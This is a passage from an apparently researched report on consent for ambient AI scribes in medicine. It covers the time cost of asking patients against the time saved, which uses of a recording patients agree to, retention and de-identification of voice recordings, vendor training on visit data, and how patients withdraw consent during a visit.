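Doctors' choices probably leave more visits unrecorded than patients' refusals do. In the randomised trial at UCLA, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), doctors used one scribe, Microsoft's DAX, in 33.5% of visits and the other, Nabla, in 29.5%. Fewer than 10% of patients declined, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Even if a tenth of all patients had refused, that would explain only about 10 of the roughly 70 unrecorded visits in every 100. In a randomised trial at the University of Wisconsin, only 22 patients (0.08%) declined, but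 clinicians typically used the scribe for 71% of notes (Afshar and Baumann, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some doctors will have forgotten the scribe or found it unhelpful for certain visits. A clinic would need to log which patients its doctors didn't ask, including each patient's age and language, to find out whether doctors' guesses about patients also play a part.

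### Does asking use up the time saved?

Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and asks all of them for permission:

20 × 30 seconds = 10 minutes

20 × 2 minutes = 40 minutes

Thirty seconds is enough to ask a patient who already knows the tool, but two minutes is realistic for a new patient. A doctor at a rural walk-in clinic told Huang and colleagues that explaining the scribe to new patients took two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute visit.

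The UCLA and Wisconsin trials provide the best estimates of the time saved. The UCLA trial randomly assigned 238 doctors to use Nabla, DAX or their usual methods for two months. Time per note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group and 18 seconds in the comparison group, so Nabla saved about 23 seconds per note, or 7.7 minutes over 20 notes. DAX made no significant difference. In Wisconsin, 66 clinicians were randomly assigned to start using Abridge in one of three waves. They spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day on documentation. After excluding some extreme values, Afshar and Baumann put the saving at about 20 minutes (0.34 hours) per eight-hour day.

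The figures of 10 and 40 minutes overstate the time spent asking, because a doctor only needs to ask when planning to record, and the doctors in the trials did not record every visit. Forty minutes of asking would cancel the saving in both trials, and even 10 minutes would exceed Nabla's. Dividing each saving by the number of recorded visits gives the longest request that would still break even.

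| Trial | Time saved per day | Recorded visits out of 20 | Break-even length of a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | 7.7 minutes | 5.9 | 78 seconds |
| Wisconsin, Abridge | 20.4 minutes | 14.2 | 86 seconds |

The calculation assumes that all the time saved came from recorded visits and that the Wisconsin clinicians also saw 20 patients a day. They saw a median of 50 a week, so many probably had quieter days and could have spent longer on each request before losing time. The UCLA estimate is also imprecise, and within its margin of error the break-even point could be anywhere from about 15 seconds to more than two minutes.

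Still, the two results are close, and *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, which was not randomised, found a similar saving of 73 seconds per recorded visit. A doctor would probably still save some time after reading out a 100-word script, which takes 40 seconds, but probably not after giving a two-minute explanation at every recorded visit.

Clinicians' own estimates of how much time an AI scribe saves them are unreliable. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours a week, while the record system's logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day. The saving also depends on the product. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians at Duke tried two scribes in turn, and one saved 3.19 minutes a day more than the other, enough time for six 30-second consent requests.

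Even when the time saved on the note matches the time spent asking for consent, the doctor asks during the visit, when time is shortest, and often saves the time later. Logs of time spent on notes don't include the conversation about consent, so the trials did not subtract it from the saving. In the Singapore study, observers timed the consultations and found no significant change in their length, but with only 169 consultations of widely varying length, they could easily have missed an extra 30 seconds.

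Scribes can benefit doctors even when they don't save time. UCLA doctors using either scribe scored about 7% better on a burnout measure than doctors without one, even though the DAX group saved no significant time. A doctor might reasonably accept a slightly longer day if it is less tiring.

### Information before the visit, confirmation in the room

Much of the explanation doesn't need a doctor. Lawrence and colleagues propose a two-step process in which the clinic sends patients information digitally before the visit and the clinician confirms their agreement in the room. Recording would be opt-in, and they suggest that patients could, for example, accept it for routine visits but not for mental health assessments.

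The clinic might send its script through the portal two days before the visit and let the patient answer "yes", "no" or "I'd like to discuss it". The doctor would see the answer on the day's schedule. If the patient had said yes, the doctor would only need to check that recording was still all right. If the patient had said no, the doctor would leave the recorder off. Patients who wanted to discuss it or hadn't answered would hear the full script.

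Messaging patients before the visit could halve the time the doctor spends asking for consent. If 12 of 20 patients had already said yes and needed a 10-second check, one had said no, and seven needed the 40-second script, the doctor would spend 6.7 minutes asking instead of 13.3. The saving depends on how many patients answer the message, which will vary between clinics.

The doctor should not reopen a refusal. The hypothetical patient XY refused on a form and then gave in when the doctor brought it up, and the same could happen after a refusal through the portal. Patients who lack internet access or can't read the language of the message would still depend on the spoken explanation. The clinic would have to set aside time for that explanation, or these patients would get a rushed version while everyone else had two days to think.

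Lawrence and colleagues proposed this process but did not test it. Their participants mostly wanted several chances to learn about the scribe and ask questions before the visit. This suggests that patients would welcome the first step, but not that they would understand more or feel freer to refuse. A health system could test the process much as Wisconsin tested the scribe, by introducing it at clinics at different times in random order. Researchers would compare what patients understood, how many refused and how long the request took. More refusals would not necessarily mean the process had failed, because some of those patients might previously have agreed under pressure.

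### The clinician's own consent

A scribe also records the clinician, including their hesitations and mistakes. Pressing the record button normally counts as legal agreement to this, but the agreement is voluntary only if the clinician was free not to record.

In early studies, clinicians could mostly choose whether to take part. Duggan and colleagues treated answering a survey before the Pennsylvania pilot as implied consent to participate, and the Wisconsin trial accepted only clinicians who were willing to use the scribe. Nearly all of the 10 Wisconsin clinicians interviewed afterwards said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital removed the scribe. But these clinicians had volunteered, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how colleagues who never signed up would feel.

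Several New York doctors feared being held to an impossible standard. One worried about liability if the software listed every complaint a patient mentioned and the doctor had missed one. Another disliked being "expected to be perfect… like a computer". They had some reason to worry, since 66 of the 103 patients said the doctor was responsible for medical errors linked to the scribe, while 25 named the vendor and 11 the hospital. A recording could also protect a doctor by showing that they raised a risk the patient later forgot, but a doctor can't know in advance whether it will help or hurt them.

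Recording can also feel like monitoring. Some clinicians told Lawrence and colleagues that they felt more accountable knowing that every interaction was recorded. Even without listening to the recordings, a hospital can usually see how often each clinician uses the scribe. The Wisconsin team tracked use to catch unexpected changes in the software, and a manager could use similar data to see who avoids it.

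The strongest objections come from Kaiser's mental health staff in California. Kaiser says the scribe is optional for clinicians and patients, according to Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*. Marcucci-Morris, a union steward, has chosen not to use it, which supports that claim, but told The Markup that managers often recommend the scribe to colleagues under investigation for late notes, as a way to avoid further discipline. Refusing could put those colleagues' jobs at risk.

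If that account is right, a therapist who can't keep up without the scribe has a strong reason to want patients to consent, and patients may notice.

Staff also say they can't get the information they need to ask patients for consent properly. Marcucci-Morris asked management in meetings about privacy safeguards and summarised the answer as "We are compliant. That's it." Pacheco said that when a colleague raised concerns, a supervisor told them it was "unprofessional" to share personal beliefs about AI at work.

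Kaiser told The Markup that clinicians must get patients' consent before using the scribe and that "No one is recorded without their knowledge and consent". It said it stores recordings for no more than 14 days, that its data processing meets HIPAA requirements and that the tool gives clinicians more time to focus on patients. Kaiser did not address the alleged pressure on staff in its reply, as The Markup reports it. It also did not answer Proof News' questions about labour concerns.

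A therapist could tell a patient about the 14-day limit. But Kaiser told Proof News only that it keeps the documentation for "a limited period", and it has said elsewhere that it does not keep the audio. These statements may be compatible if the last one means that Kaiser doesn't keep the audio permanently, but a therapist answering a patient's question could still easily get it wrong.

The dispute is also about jobs. In March 2026, 2,400 Kaiser mental health workers held a 24-hour strike, with fears about AI a key issue, according to Michigan Public's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026). Their union wants a contract that limits new technology to assisting staff, and Marcucci-Morris is on its bargaining team, so these accounts come from one side of a negotiation. But Lisa Whelan, a therapist in a Kaiser pain clinic, told Proof News that the tool's draft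 notes are "pretty darn good", though she wants the recordings destroyed once the note is finished.

Some therapists also expect Kaiser to use the time saved to give them more patients. There is a little evidence that scribes increase visits. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports a small increase, about half a visit a week, among clinicians who used one, but it doesn't show that managers demanded it. Still, a therapist who expects a fuller schedule has less reason to agree to being recorded. Jess Metzinger, a social worker at Kaiser's Walnut Creek office, told Proof News, "Is five minutes of my time worth the possibility of a data breach?"

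## Which uses a patient has agreed to

The scope of consent is the set of uses, users and storage periods that a patient has agreed to. A patient who lets a doctor record a visit for the notes has not agreed to everything else a hospital or vendor could do with the recording. For any other use, the hospital needs new permission or a legal rule that allows the use without it.

Using a recording in ways the patient has not agreed to can be a crime. Gerke and Simon describe *US v Hollern*, in which a court convicted a chiropractor under the federal Wiretap Act. The patients had signed forms allowing recordings for medical purposes, but the chiropractor used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in persuading patients to accept long courses of treatment and, preferably, pay in advance. The Act normally requires only one participant's consent, so the conviction probably depended on the exception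 for recordings made for a criminal or tortious purpose. The signed forms were no defence because sales coaching is not a medical purpose.

### One recording, six uses

Suppose a patient with diabetes says during a recorded visit that they have been skipping insulin since losing shifts at work. The table lists six uses of that recording. The column on expectations is a judgement about what a patient would expect if they had heard only that software will help write the notes.

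| Use | Who mainly benefits | Would the patient expect it? | Further permission under US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the note | The patient and the doctor | Yes | None |
| Choosing billing codes | The clinic | Partly, since patients know that clinics bill for visits | None |
| Suggesting diagnoses or treatments | The patient, if the suggestions are good | Probably not | None from the patient, though the software may count as a medical device |
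| Scoring the doctor's communication | The clinic and its later patients | Probably not | Usually none, if the clinic is improving its own care |
| Training the vendor's models | The vendor and its later customers | Probably not | Usually the patient's written authorisation for identifiable data, but none for de-identified data |
| Research | Researchers and future patients | No | Consent and written authorisation, unless an ethics board waives them or the data are de-identified |

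HIPAA permits much more than this patient would expect. It normally counts the first four uses as treatment, payment or running the clinic, so the clinic can do all four without asking the patient, unless a state law requires more.

Billing is the least noticeable of these uses. A fuller note can justify a higher charge, and the remark about insulin might help show that the visit was complex. The blog Awesome Capital (2026) quotes researchers who expect the organisation that adopts a scribe to capture "much, if not all, of the additional spending". They concede that some of this spending may only pay for a more lucrative code for the same visit. A patient who pays part of the bill could then owe more because of something they said. The clinic takes a risk too. *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, warns that an inaccurate AI-drafted note that supports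 a claim can lead to an investigation under the False Claims Act, the federal law against overbilling the government.

Vendors are also adding functions to their products. *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout* (Pennic, 2026) describes Abridge's expansion from notes into billing codes and decision support during the visit, and its work with the insurers Aetna and Cigna to base claims directly on the conversation. A patient who agreed to the scribe a year ago may therefore have agreed to a product that did much less than it does now.

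Patients are more comfortable with AI writing notes than with AI helping to reason about their care. Of the 103 New York patients surveyed by Lawrence and colleagues, 63.1% were comfortable with AI writing routine notes, 42.7% with AI supporting the reasoning behind treatment plans and 30.1% with AI supporting diagnosis. At least 34 of the 65 patients who were comfortable with note-writing were therefore not comfortable with AI supporting diagnosis. One patient wanted a transcript for the record but said, "I don't love the idea of the tool diagnosing me".

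These percentages are imprecise. In the same survey, 77 patients were comfortable with their doctor using the scribe, but only 65 were comfortable with it generating notes, which is what a scribe does. The wording of the questions evidently changed some answers. The fall from notes to diagnosis is probably too large to be explained by wording alone, but 30.1% is not a reliable estimate of the share of patients who would refuse a diagnostic feature in a real clinic.

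Some diagnostic software analyses how patients sound as well as what they say. *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups* (Yuhan, Swain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft and the startup Canary Speech have worked on adding vocal biomarkers, features of the voice that may indicate illness, to the Dragon Copilot scribe. The aim is to detect mental health and cognitive conditions early. A patient who came about insulin and agreed to a recording to help with the notes would not expect a screening test for depression or dementia. The patient might welcome the test, but the clinic should ask first, as it would before any other test whose results could be upsetting.

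Features that go beyond transcription may also change the software's legal status. Gerke and Simon think software that only transcribes is unlikely to be a medical device under federal law. McDermott advises clinics to check whether adding prompts during the visit would make the software a device. Device rules cover safety and effectiveness, so meeting them would not show that a patient had agreed to the software's use.

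Scoring the doctor's communication could help the patient with diabetes if it taught the doctor to notice remarks about money. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, go further and argue that checking care against guidelines should be a stated purpose of recording. They write that patients now accept an intrusion mostly for the institution's convenience, but that an auditor with a transcript could protect them by checking whether a doctor had honestly discussed the alternatives to an operation. They acknowledge that patients may not see audits as protection, and that doctors may start talking for the auditor's benefit. To limit that, they want to keep these audits separate from discipline and state any exception in the consent materials.

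### What remains after the doctor signs the note

One visit can produce audio, a transcript, summaries, a draft note and system logs. Foley & Lardner point out that each has its own rules on access and storage. A promise to delete "the recording" may apply only to the audio.

| Material | How long it usually lasts | Why someone might reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Days to months, with the vendor | It preserves tone and hesitation, and allows others to check the transcript |
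| Transcript | Usually as long as the audio | Software can search and analyse it cheaply |
| Draft note | Sometimes as long as the medical record | Comparing it with the signed note shows what the doctor changed |
| De-identified data | No limit under HIPAA | The holder can use it for almost any purpose |

No common standard governs these retention periods. A 2026 analysis by Gerke and Simon, summarised by Misrai and colleagues, found that vendors differ in how they handle audio, transcripts and notes. A patient who knows only that a clinic uses an AI scribe therefore knows almost nothing about how long the files are kept. The clinic has to look up the retention periods in its own contract.

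A clinic may have to keep a recording past its deletion deadline. Foley & Lardner notes that a clinic facing a lawsuit may have to preserve files it would otherwise delete. McDermott warns that busy doctors may put off finishing their notes because they know a recording exists. The recording or transcript could then become part of the medical record by default, and the clinic might have to keep it for years. Alaap Shah, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, recommends that the medical record include only content a clinician has reviewed, and that separate policies cover drafts and system logs.

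Deleting everything immediately isn't always best for patients. If the transcript is wrong and the audio is gone, the doctor can check it only against memory. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* (2026) argues that deletion can also erase the patient's account in their own words, which matters most for patients whose accounts doctors tend to play down. But the longer a file exists, the more chances there are for a leak or a legal demand. Misrai and colleagues suggest keeping the audio only until the clinician has checked the transcript, or for a short fixed period of quality checks. This seems a sensible default for a scribe, since the main reason for keeping the audio ends when the doctor has corrected the note.

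Research can justify storing recordings for much longer, provided patients know about it. In a Mayo Clinic study, *Longitudinal and Multimodal Recording System to Capture Real-World Patient-Clinician Conversations*, patients and clinicians give written consent before researchers record visits on audio and 360-degree video. The researchers may keep the identifiable recordings in a registry with no set end date. Participants agree to this, though it is far more intrusive than a scribe that keeps audio for 14 days.

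### Why a voice without a name is not anonymous

De-identification means removing the details that connect health information to a person. HHS, the US health department, accepts two methods under HIPAA. In one, an organisation removes specified identifiers, such as names, most dates and phone numbers, and must not know of any way to identify the patient from what is left. In the other, a qualified expert determines that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis. HHS acknowledges that some risk remains with either method.

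The list of identifiers includes "voice prints", measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker. Deleting the patient's name therefore does not de-identify a recording if software can still compute a voice print from it. Gerke and Simon describe two solutions. The hospital can use software to alter the voice, or it can destroy the audio and keep a de-identified transcript.

In *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024) acted as attackers to test how easily someone could recognise a patient's voice. They trained software to match named recordings of celebrity interviews from YouTube with unnamed recordings, using only the sound. The software turned each recording into 192 numbers that represent the speaker's voice, then scored how similar each pair of recordings was.

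The attack worked well when the software had few voices to search. With 100,000 comparisons, about 98% of its matches were right. With six million, only about 41% were right. Wiepert and colleagues concluded that identification is possible in specific circumstances but that the risk in practice appears small.

That conclusion is about attackers who have only the sound. Someone who also knows the clinic and the week of the visit has far fewer voices to search, and the attack worked best when there were few voices. Clinic visits also consist of connected speech. In tests on Mayo Clinic recordings, the software was generally better at matching sentences across different speaking tasks than at matching a held vowel such as "aaah". Patients also identify themselves through what they say. Neither altering the voice nor using a transcript instead would hide a patient who talks about losing shifts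 at the town's only paper mill.

Yuhan and colleagues interviewed representatives of 11 vocal biomarker companies and report that voice data were "acknowledged as inherently non-anonymizable". The practical risk that Wiepert and colleagues found is small, but a voice can remain identifiable even if few people have the means or motive to identify it. A clinic can truthfully tell patients that identification is unlikely, but it shouldn't call the audio anonymous.

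### How a vendor can train on recordings without asking

A vendor generally can't use identifiable patient information for its own purposes. Removing the identifiers is itself a use of the information, but the clinic can authorise it in the contract. Once the vendor has done this properly, it may use the de-identified information for any purpose, subject to other laws, according to an HHS answer reproduced in Accountable's *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate*. That answer concerns organisations that exchange health records, but its reasoning applies to other vendors that handle patient information for a clinic.

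Some scribe contracts may allow vendors to train models on anonymised data, according to the New York Times article on AI scribes. The clinic signs the contract and the vendor removes the identifiers, both without the patient's involvement, and HIPAA then no longer applies to the data. The anonymised copy can also outlast the original, so a clinic may delete the audio within 30 days as promised while text derived from it remains in a training set.

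There is a reasonable case for training scribe software on de-identified visits. The software makes mistakes with accents and in crowded rooms, and training on real visits should reduce these mistakes for later patients. Pennic reports that Abridge handles more than 100 million conversations a year. Few patients would notice any effect from the use of one de-identified visit.

Still, the vendor gains a commercial asset from a conversation the patient had in order to get care. *Beyond human ears*, a 2025 article on the risks of scribes, argues that patients may not expect their conversations to train commercial AI, and that using them without consent could damage trust, especially in communities with a history of medical exploitation. One of the New York patients accepted new technology "as long as it doesn't involve selling personal data to third parties". Removing names reduces the privacy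 risk but does not answer an objection to the sale. Asking for consent to training would also be prudent, since the parents suing Dayton Children's Hospital have made training on families' conversations a central complaint.

### Three routes to analysing visits

Three US projects show how differently researchers and hospitals can get permission to study what happens in visits.

Patients and clinicians at Duke University gave written or electronic consent to a study approved by an institutional review board, the committee that oversees research ethics. *An Agentic AI System for Multi-Framework Communication Coding* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 174 recordings of rheumatology and women's health visits, 54 to develop the system and 120 to test it. Two AI coders labelled each transcript for behaviour such as empathy, open-ended questions and signs of bias, and another AI model resolved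 differences between their labels. The researchers cannot share the transcripts publicly.

Such analysis is now cheap enough for a hospital to apply to every visit. The AI system took five to eight minutes per transcript and cost about $1.25, while human coders needed 60 to 90 minutes for a half-hour recording. Its overall score for agreement with human coders was 95.6%, but a high score was easy to get because the humans had found nothing to label in about 98% of the speaking turns. The system missed 768 labels and added 1,253 that the transcripts or rules did not support. It may be good enough to find patterns across a clinic, but a manager who used it to judge one doctor's empathy could easily be wrong. The Duke clinicians had agreed to take part in research, and that consent would not cover a performance review.

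Researchers at the University of California, Irvine did not have to ask patients before studying their clinical notes, because the institutional review board waived both consent and HIPAA authorisation. For *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) extracted 98,331 pairs of draft and final note sections from the health record and analysed the 66,297 in which the final section contained text. US research rules allow a waiver if, among other conditions, the study poses minimal risk and researchers could not practicably do it without one.

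The team searched for 251 terms that can stigmatise patients. Doctors added at least one such term in 5,453 sections and removed at least one in 3,307. The list is crude, since its most common match was "control", which has many neutral uses in medicine. But the comparison needed drafts from many doctors, and asking every patient for consent might have produced a small and unusual sample. Patients also have an interest in someone checking how doctors describe them.

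A waiver of consent is easier to defend for these notes than for audio. The notes already existed for the patients' care, and the researchers counted words in them. Studying audio in the same way would require a hospital to keep recordings it would otherwise delete, including remarks the doctor left out of the note. If patients had been told the audio would be deleted within two weeks, keeping it under a waiver would also break a promise they may have relied on.

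The US Department of Veterans Affairs used a third route, a quality improvement programme. Staff invited patients in the waiting room to carry an audio recorder into their visit. Patients could hide it or carry it openly, and could switch it off at any time. *Implementation of a patient-collected audio recording audit & feedback quality improvement program* (Ball, Weiner and colleagues, 2021) covers 4,496 recorded visits with 666 clinicians at six sites. Trained people, not software, listened for moments when a doctor noticed or missed something important in a patient's life. For example, a patient might be skipping insulin because of lost wages, in which case prescribing more would not help.

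This arrangement removes much of the pressure the New York doctors described. Veterans could refuse without telling their doctor, and those who agreed controlled the recorder. Of 800 veterans surveyed, 91% felt comfortable recording the visit, although some worried that they were "spying" on their doctors. All of them had volunteered, so the figure is weak evidence about veterans who declined.

The clinicians had less choice. Ball and colleagues explain that quality improvement, unlike research, is generally not optional for clinicians. A hospital's quality committee oversees it instead of an IRB. The programme compensated with strict limits on use. Doctors received examples without names, nobody could use the findings to punish them, and only the doctors themselves could request their individual results. In the surveys, more than 62% of clinicians were comfortable with having been recorded.

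Whether a use counts as quality improvement or research depends on its aim. Scoring empathy is quality improvement if a hospital does it to train its own staff, and research if the aim is to produce generalisable knowledge. The patient's voice is equally exposed either way, so a clinic that relies on the quality improvement label to avoid asking patients should at least follow the veterans' programme and use volunteers.

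### One broad consent or several choices

A hospital could ask patients a single question, seeking broad consent to every present and future use. Staff then wouldn't have to track who agreed to what. Researchers could later study questions that nobody had thought of at the time of the visit. Asking for consent to research separately could also cause them a problem, because the patients who say yes may differ from those who say no.

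But broad consent works badly for patients who accept only some uses, and the New York survey suggests that many do. A patient who wants the doctor's full attention but doesn't want to help train a company's software has to accept both or neither. If the patient accepts, the hospital has a signature for training but no evidence that the patient wanted it. If the patient refuses, the clinic loses a recording that the patient was happy to allow.

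The main objection to asking about each use separately is that a long list of questions tires people. Five extra questions at ten seconds each would stretch a 40-second script to 90 seconds, longer than the 78 to 86 seconds that scribes saved per recorded visit in the UCLA and Wisconsin trials. Patients given six boxes may also tick them all to get on with the appointment, and their agreement would then mean less than a considered answer to one question. Two of the 11 companies that Yuhan and colleagues interviewed do use item-by-item checkboxes, but for people who have volunteered to give voice samples rather than for patients at an appointment.

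A clinic can avoid most of this by asking only about the uses it makes of recordings, and by grouping uses that patients are likely to see as one. One question can cover drafting the note and billing for the visit, as long as the clinician mentions both. If the vendor trains its models on recordings, that needs a second question. Diagnostic suggestions need a third, because many patients who accept software-drafted notes are uneasy about software suggesting diagnoses. Most clinics would then offer patients two or three choices at most. They can wait to ask about research until there is a study to describe.

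In the exam room, the clinic only has to ask about the note. It can put the other questions on the patient portal, where patients can answer without the doctor watching, and treat a blank answer as a no. To ask about training the software, it could write: "May the company keep a copy with your name removed to improve its software? Someone might still recognise your voice. Your care will be the same either way."

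A clinic can set some limits without asking each patient, by excluding a subject for everyone. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* (2026) describes a California institution that forbids staff to use its scribe for care involving abortion, contraception, fertility or gender-affirming treatment, and requires them to stop recording if one of these comes up. This rule protects patients who would not have thought to ask for an exclusion, but it also denies the scribe to those who would have wanted it.

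Letting patients accept some uses and refuse others is useful only if the clinic can carry out their choices. Someone has to pass each refusal to the vendor, and the vendor has to be able to leave that patient's recordings out of its training data. If the contract lets the vendor de-identify and reuse everything, the vendor will still use the recordings of a patient who says no to training. The clinic would need to change the contract before offering the choice.

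## How long consent lasts and how it is withdrawn

A patient who agrees to a scribe at a visit for a sore throat may come back six months later about a miscarriage. The first consent covers the second visit only if the clinic treats consent as lasting that long. Patients also need a way to withdraw consent, including partway through a visit.

### Once, yearly, at each visit or throughout it

If a clinic asks for consent only once, a yes covers every later visit until the patient objects. Nabla's sample script, for example, asks patients to accept the tool "during our visit and future visits" but doesn't say how to cancel. A patient who thought the question was about that day's appointment may not realise a year later that the clinic still treats them as having consented.

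Yearly consent expires, so the clinic has to ask again even if the patient never raises the subject. Expiry also limits how long an outdated explanation can stay in use. If a clinic relies only on yearly forms and changes vendors, patients will wait about six months on average to hear about the change, and some will wait almost a year.

Asking for consent at each visit lets patients consider what that visit is about before they decide. CTRC tells California clinicians to get explicit consent before recording each visit, and warns that a written form should not "replace or undermine" that consent.

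Continuous consent lasts only while the patient remains willing. The doctor doesn't have to keep asking, but stops recording when the patient wants to stop, and checks that the patient is still willing when the conversation turns to something they may not have expected to discuss. Patients can forget that a phone on the desk is recording. Lawrence and colleagues cite earlier work on sensors in healthcare suggesting that patients may benefit from periodic reminders that a recording is under way.

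*Artificial Intelligence & Victim Services*, a guide from the National Network to End Domestic Violence, explains that programmes funded under the US Violence Against Women Act generally need written, informed and time-limited consent before disclosing a survivor's identifying information. The rule doesn't apply to most clinics, but they could also let consent expire unless it is renewed.

Clinics should expect to keep track of consents themselves. Microsoft's terms for its Dragon Copilot scribe make the customer "solely responsible" for "obtaining and renewing" consents and require it to produce evidence of them on request.

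### Yearly forms and spoken requests at UC San Diego Health

According to Sisson, in *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, UC San Diego Health requires written consent once a year, plus spoken consent at every visit from the patient and everyone else in the exam room. It asks for consent far more often than the sample script from its vendor, Nabla, would require.

Suppose a patient with rheumatoid arthritis visits the clinic every month. The yearly form can explain things that seldom change, such as which company receives the audio and how long the company keeps it. At each visit, the doctor then only has to ask whether recording is all right today. If asking takes ten seconds, that adds up to two minutes a year, compared with eight minutes for reading out a 40-second script every time.

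One claim in *Washington v. Sutter Health* is that California clinics need written authorisation before sending audio to a vendor. A signed form that names the vendor and has an end date would come closer to meeting that standard than spoken consent.

The signature risks making the spoken question a formality. A doctor who says "You've already signed for this, so I'll start" is telling the patient rather than asking. Sisson's account of the policy comes from what the health system told a newspaper after the lawsuit against Sharp, which doesn't show how often staff follow it.

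Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Sisson that consent should be separate from other paperwork and that patients should be able to rescind it. "Once every 10 years is not enough," she said. Her point is a good argument against asking only once, but it doesn't show that 12 months is better than six or 18. A year is probably just a convenient interval for a clinic that already updates other forms.

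### Patients who change their minds during a visit

Huang and colleagues studied how scribes affect conversations in family medicine. Between September and November 2024, they recruited 17 Toronto-area family doctors who had used a scribe. Two researchers shadowed five of them in their clinics for up to four hours each and then interviewed them. The other 12 demonstrated or described how they used the scribe, in 90-minute sessions that included an interview. The researchers then sorted the notes and transcripts into themes.

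Seven of the 17 doctors described patients whose willingness to share information depended on the scribe. One recalled a patient who agreed to the scribe and later asked to have it turned off. The doctor said this usually happened when patients were already vulnerable and under stress. Another doctor's patient didn't want a very sensitive issue recorded, even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the patient did not want "somebody else to formulate an opinion or note". If so, storing the recording for less time would not have helped, because the patient objected to software writing about them at all.

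Huang and colleagues suggest treating consent as "an ongoing negotiation across the encounter" instead of a single agreement. The doctors' stories support the idea that a patient's initial consent may not last the whole visit, but they don't show how often patients change their minds. The researchers interviewed no patients, and 14 of the 17 doctors were satisfied with their scribe. Some doctors also avoided introducing the scribe at visits they expected to be sensitive, and the researchers couldn't observe those visits because they left the room whenever the scribe wasn't in use.

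"Negotiation" is also a risky word for this, because it could describe how the hypothetical patient XY's doctor turned a refusal into a yes. A patient who wants the recorder off should only have to say so.

Huang and colleagues recommend visible pause controls and a clear sign that recording is on. Patients usually depend on the clinician to control the recording. UC Davis Health's *Clinical Note-Taking Technology* says that the clinician starts, stops and pauses it. Penn Medicine and UCSF Health say that patients can ask for a pause at any time, but they have to interrupt the doctor to do so. A pause button within the patient's reach would make pausing easier.

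### Agreeing to a recording and still holding back

Many patients will find it easier to leave something out than to ask the doctor to stop recording. Of the 103 patients in the New York survey by Lawrence and colleagues, 35.0% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illegal activity.

Many of these patients were willing to be recorded. In the same survey, 84 patients agreed to the brief consent script and 53 expected to censor themselves about illegal activity, so the two groups must overlap:

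84 + 53 − 103 = 34

At least 34 patients, or 40% of those who agreed, would therefore have consented and still been more likely to withhold information. The same calculation gives at least 23 patients for sexual health and 17 for mental health. The questions were hypothetical, and patients also hide things from doctors who take notes by hand, so the survey can't show how much information doctors lose because of scribes.

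Agreeing to a recording and speaking freely are separate decisions. A patient may agree because they want the doctor's full attention and expect to talk only about a sore knee, then reach a subject on which a record could hurt them. In the article on The Markup's site, Nicole Alvarez, a technology policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, warns that the stigma around mental health can affect people's jobs, child custody, immigration cases and security clearances. Adriana Webb, a social worker at Kaiser in Los Angeles, said that patients with diagnoses such as HIV often don't want the diagnosis in their chart at all. For those patients, pausing the recorder isn't enough if the doctor then types the same information into the note.

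Patients who hold back information can get the wrong treatment. UTHealth Houston's *Does Being Recorded Change the Conversation?* compares two ways a patient might describe the same problem. The patient might say they stopped taking a medication three months ago after losing their job, or say only, "I've missed a few doses."

Suppose the medication is for blood pressure, which is high at this visit. A doctor who hears the full story can look for a cheaper drug, but one who hears only about a few missed doses may decide the drug is too weak and prescribe a second one, which the patient can't afford either. If the patient later finds work and starts taking both, their blood pressure could drop too far.

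XY's silence may have done similar harm, since XY had wondered whether drug use was causing some new symptoms. UTHealth Houston points out that hospitals can easily measure how quickly doctors finish notes, but not what patients withhold.

A high consent rate is weak evidence that patients are comfortable being recorded. UTHealth Houston suggests that some patients may speak more freely if they know the clinician can pause the recording. The best time to remind them is probably just before a sensitive question, since a patient who came in about a knee problem had little reason to remember that pausing was possible.

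### A disclosure ten minutes into a visit

Suppose a patient comes to the clinic alone about headaches and agrees to a recording. Ten minutes in, they say the headaches began after their partner pushed them against a wall.

NNEDV advises that keeping AI out of any confidential or therapeutic conversation is safest, but this visit didn't start as one. The doctor could say, "I'm pausing the recording while we talk about this," and show the patient the screen. It makes sense for the doctor to pause without being asked, because the patient can ask to resume recording and shouldn't have to think about software at that moment.

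But the recording already contains what the patient said about their partner. The table shows what the doctor can do about it.

| Action | Rest of the conversation | Transcript and draft note | Vendor's copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No recording until someone resumes | Still include the disclosure | Remain |
| Stopping | No recording unless someone starts a new one | Still include the disclosure | Remain |
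| Deleting in the app | No recording unless someone starts a new one | May disappear from the doctor's view, but text already in the chart remains | May remain for days or years, depending on the vendor |
| Editing the draft | No effect | The note can leave out the disclosure, but the transcript still has it | Remain |

A paused recording is easy to resume, sometimes by accident. According to Abridge's *Pause and Resume a Recording*, the app pauses when the clinician answers a phone call, and recording should resume when the clinician returns to the app. This is a reason to check the screen after any interruption. If a patient doesn't want the rest of the conversation recorded, stopping is safer than pausing. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* explain that a stopped session is complete, so recording more requires starting a new recording.

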